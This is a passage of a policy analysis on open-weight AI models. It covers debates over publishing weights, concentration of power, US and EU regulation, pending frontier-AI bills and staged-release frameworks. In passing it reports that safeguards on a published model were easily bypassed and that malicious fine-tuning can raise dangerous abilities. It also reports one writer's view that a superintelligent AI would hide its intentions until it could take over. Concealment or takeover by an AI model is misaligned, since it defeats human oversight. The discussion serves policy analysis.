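Even in software, defenders benefit from having a model first. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations early access to its cyber models without handing over the weights. But vetting tends to leave out small hospitals and volunteer programmers, who also have systems to protect. A developer could serve both groups by giving vetted defenders early access and releasing the weights later, if the remaining danger was acceptable.

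### Who controls AI if the best models stay closed

Another argument for open weights is that they limit the power of AI companies. If most work comes to depend on AI, and only a few companies control the best models, those companies can set prices, forbid uses they dislike and cut off customers. Someone who holds a model's weights can run it without their permission. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared a future with open weights to living as "free yeomen" and one without them to living as "corporate serfs".

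Start-ups made a commercial version of this argument two days before the big companies' letter. Y Combinator, an investor in new companies, and 178 other founders and companies cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. They wrote that denying founders models available abroad would be "a tax on intelligence", according to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also defended open models.

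Having the weights gives someone only part of this independence. Alexander noted that people can use a downloaded model but can't use it to build a leading laboratory. Open weights still make customers less dependent on closed developers by giving them an alternative, but they leave control of the next generation of models with those who can afford to train it.

Amodei was more worried about a state concentrating power. He argued that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. That danger exists whether or not Chinese companies publish other models. Someone could agree with him about this and still want open weights as a check on companies, including Anthropic.

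### The claim that others will publish anyway

Opponents of restrictions often argue that somebody else will release a comparable model, and that criminals will download it regardless of American law. They say a restriction would therefore burden only people who obey it. Alexander summarised the argument as "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI".

This is a convincing argument against banning American companies from using Chinese models. Amodei made nearly the same point when he said that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The Atlantic Council also raised practical problems. It isn't clear how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, or a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved.

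The argument that equivalent models are already available is much weaker when the new model is better than every existing open one. Publishing it gives attackers access to such a model sooner. If a rival would publish something similar in six months, defenders lose six months of preparation.

The prediction is also uncertain. By late 2026 Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to China's leading models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. If every developer justifies a release by pointing to the others' releases, all of them may publish models that each would have preferred to hold back. A shared limit could solve that problem, but only if Chinese developers accepted it too.

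### Testing first or waiting for a disaster

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He instead proposed that the United States keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. He thought China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it too.

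He didn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but that wouldn't help a developer of open weights. A single rule for both could therefore block some open releases while allowing closed models of the same ability. Alexander found Amodei's position ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and an exemption for harmless models leaves it largely unclear how those should be treated.

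Alexander was neutral. He doubted that open weights could last, but opposed putting effort into a ban now. He argued that societies hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after them, so preventive action is worth the political effort only when the first disaster would come too late to learn from. He thought a takeover by superintelligent AI would be that kind of disaster, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He expected criminal hacking to give plenty of warning, with governments acting after a few expensive attacks, long before the internet collapsed.

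He also expected a warning in biology. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed nobody, and he thought AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He acknowledged the best objection, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI improves so quickly, that nobody may try one between those two points. The objection is stronger because banning open weights after the first serious attack could stop new releases but would leave the attacker's model on thousands of hard drives. His strategy works if the first disaster is small and the models already published can't cause a much larger one.

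In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, but warn about the cumulative effect of many releases. They ask for evidence about each model, which puts their position closer to Amodei's than to the letter's. They don't settle who should collect that evidence or have the power to act on it.

### What each side stood to gain

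Other signatories besides Nvidia also had something to gain. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers that run open models, and start-ups want cheap models to build on. Anthropic was preparing to go public while open models were undercutting its prices. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded 01.AI, a Chinese open-model company that competes with Anthropic, wrote that who hadn't signed the letter was "far more interesting" than who had.

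OpenAI's position was less clear. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds, yet OpenAI then signed the letter. It told the Times that open and closed models both had a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Amodei's denial that Anthropic wanted a ban doesn't necessarily contradict the report, because chip controls and action against distillation also restrict Chinese rivals. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power, with security added on.

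These interests explain who took which side, but the arguments have to be judged separately. Amodei's rejection of a ban deserves some weight because a ban would have helped his company by protecting it from Chinese competitors, though the chip controls he preferred would also help it.

### American and European rules before K3

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models rather than restrict them. The agency had found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify limits on the models then available. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs, and keep the ability to act if the risk grew, none of which required anything of developers.

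The Biden administration followed the same approach in a January 2025 rule that limited exports of the most powerful models' weights. The rule exempted published weights, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration withdrew it that May.

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and promoted open models. It said they were valuable to start-ups, researchers and businesses with sensitive data, and expressed hope that American ones would become the standard in much of the world. It left developers to decide whether to publish their models, and proposed better access to computing for start-ups and academics. The 2024 advice had rested on a lack of evidence, so new evidence could have changed it. The Action Plan added competition with China as a strategic reason for openness, which would remain even if the evidence of risk became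 stronger.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence, and publish information on its architecture and use, do not have to keep the documentation or provide the information to those companies. They must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

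Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence isn't free and open-source if it makes some commercial users seek a separate agreement. Kimi K3's licence requires this of large companies that sell access to the model, so Moonshot probably can't claim the open-source exemption for K3.

The exemption also excludes models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add other models. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues note that anyone who modifies a model heavily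 enough to change its abilities or risk can become responsible for it as a new provider.

### Washington and Chinese models after July 2026

In August 2026 the White House agreed on a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It left out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text, which the White House didn't plan to publish, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies that want the government's goodwill.

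The administration kept discussing other policies for Chinese models without adopting them. In 2025 it had considered letting American companies host the models only if the companies guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. It had also considered a trade blacklist and an official warning against using the models. After the companies protested in July, it turned to making American open models more competitive, The Decoder reported.

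By November the Trump administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* described this as a "name and shame" campaign and said officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. The measure would have affected companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service.

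Some members of Congress wanted firmer action. The Independent's *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies* (2025) covered an early attempt, the No Adversarial AI Act. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, two Republican committee chairmen again called for banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and for removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. DeepSeek was the only one already excluded from civilian agencies, under a Department of Homeland Security order, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

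A government can more easily choose its own software than forbid everyone else to use a freely available file. According to Outlook India, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, said an outright ban might violate the constitutional protection of speech. He suggested instead setting purchasing rules for government contractors and publishing findings about security risks. Either measure could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but criminals could still get the models.

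Amodei's other proposals had more support in Congress. Republican Bill Huizenga drafted a bill in April to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly distil American models and consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that House leaders of both parties supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill in November. These measures could slow future Chinese releases but wouldn't affect any model already published.

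### What the bills would ask of a developer

None of the main American proposals would ban open weights as a category. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. Members of the House had proposed a separate shutdown power.

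| Proposal | What a covered developer would have to do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a report on each model's abilities and risks; larger developers also publish a safety framework and pay for outside checks | In the House since July, revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Admit government testers, meet federal safety standards and accept liability for some of a model's actions | Discussion draft |
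| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to stop or shut down the system | In a House committee |

As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That could leave out strong open models. A common estimate of training calculations is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

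A mixture-of-experts model that used 60 billion parameters for each token and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but its training would use only about a seventh of the computing needed for the American bill to apply. With distillation, a developer can reach the same ability with less training of its own, which would leave the model even further below the American threshold.

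The bill's July text defines deployment as making a model "available in interstate or foreign commerce", according to Rep. Trahan's office, which seems to include publishing weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk contains a version of the marginal-risk test, counting help with a biological or cyber weapon only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". Taken literally, this wording means each open release could reduce what counts as dangerous in the next one, as in the table of website break-ins.

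The government could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days. Like a European recall, such an order would come too late for published weights. The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, when the government could still prevent an open model from spreading. Hashim and colleagues wrote that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that the government had partly moved away from the voluntary reviews of August.

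Government testing under the SAFE AI Act would likewise come before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, presents the bill as a minimum that states could exceed. Its liability clause could matter more to open developers than the tests, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Congress applied the clause to downloaded copies, a developer would be responsible for systems it couldn't see. If Congress excluded those copies, publishing the weights could become a way to avoid liability. Tse and colleagues consider responsibility for modified models unsettled.

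The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not cover most open-weight models, though it might look like a ban on them because no developer could keep the power to shut down copies on other people's machines. The act covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Few companies earn that much from a model they give away.

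An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, addressed open weights more directly. Biometric Update reported that the 2025 Senate bill would forbid developers to deploy the most powerful models, explicitly including through open-source release, unless they complied with a federal testing programme. It wasn't among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues took seriously a year later.

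Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures wouldn't begin for 18 months.

### Between publishing and withholding

Several proposals would let a developer publish some weights while limiting the danger. In a staged release, the developer offers the model first to vetted testers, then through its own service, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai did roughly this with GLM-5.3, giving it to security partners before widening access and then publishing the weights. The delay may have given defenders time to prepare, but Anthropic's researchers still got past the published model's safeguards easily.

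A staged release works as a safety test only if the developer decides beforehand what finding would make it stop. With a capability threshold, the developer chooses a test of dangerous ability, sets a limit, and commits to not publishing a model that exceeds it. Tse and colleagues argue, as Wallace and colleagues had at OpenAI, that the developer should test the version a well-funded attacker could make. If the limit is 60 points, and a model scores 40 as released but 65 after malicious fine-tuning, the developer should treat its score as 65, which is over the limit.

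Tse and colleagues build these ideas into a complete procedure. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote the framework with Z.ai and published it in November 2026. It asks developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could withstand the harm. They then place the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even after people modify the model. The developer publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of harm.
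- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or offers the model through a service while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons. The developer suspends the release.

The framework sets stricter limits for open models than for closed ones and directs developers to review how risk accumulates over successive releases. But it also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. A model in that group in 2028 could still be more dangerous than any model published in 2026, so preventing dangerous releases would depend mostly on the red lines. The framework leaves much of the classification to the developer's judgment and requires no outside approval. Z.ai's participation makes it more likely that at least one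 major open developer will use the procedure, but it also means that a company with models to release helped decide how strict the procedure should be.

The framework leaves out the risk that people lose control of an AI system, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release increases it. Alexander thought open-weight models could not be kept aligned permanently, since anyone can retrain them. A developer worried about losing control would need limits beyond those in the framework.

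Access controls are another compromise. A developer could give the weights only to researchers and companies that prove who they are, or sites such as Hugging Face could check users who download the riskiest models. This would preserve much of the value for research and business, but the controls work only while every recipient keeps the weights private. Licence conditions are even easier to escape, because people who re-upload modified models don't always keep the original terms.

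Modular training might eventually let developers release models without their dangerous abilities. A developer would try to confine an ability such as advanced virology to a separate section of the network, then publish the model without that section. Vetted laboratories could still use the complete version. Anthropic has pursued such research with the company AE Studio, and Amodei called it promising for open models. So far the method has worked only at small scale, and an attacker could still supply the missing text, as with filtered models.
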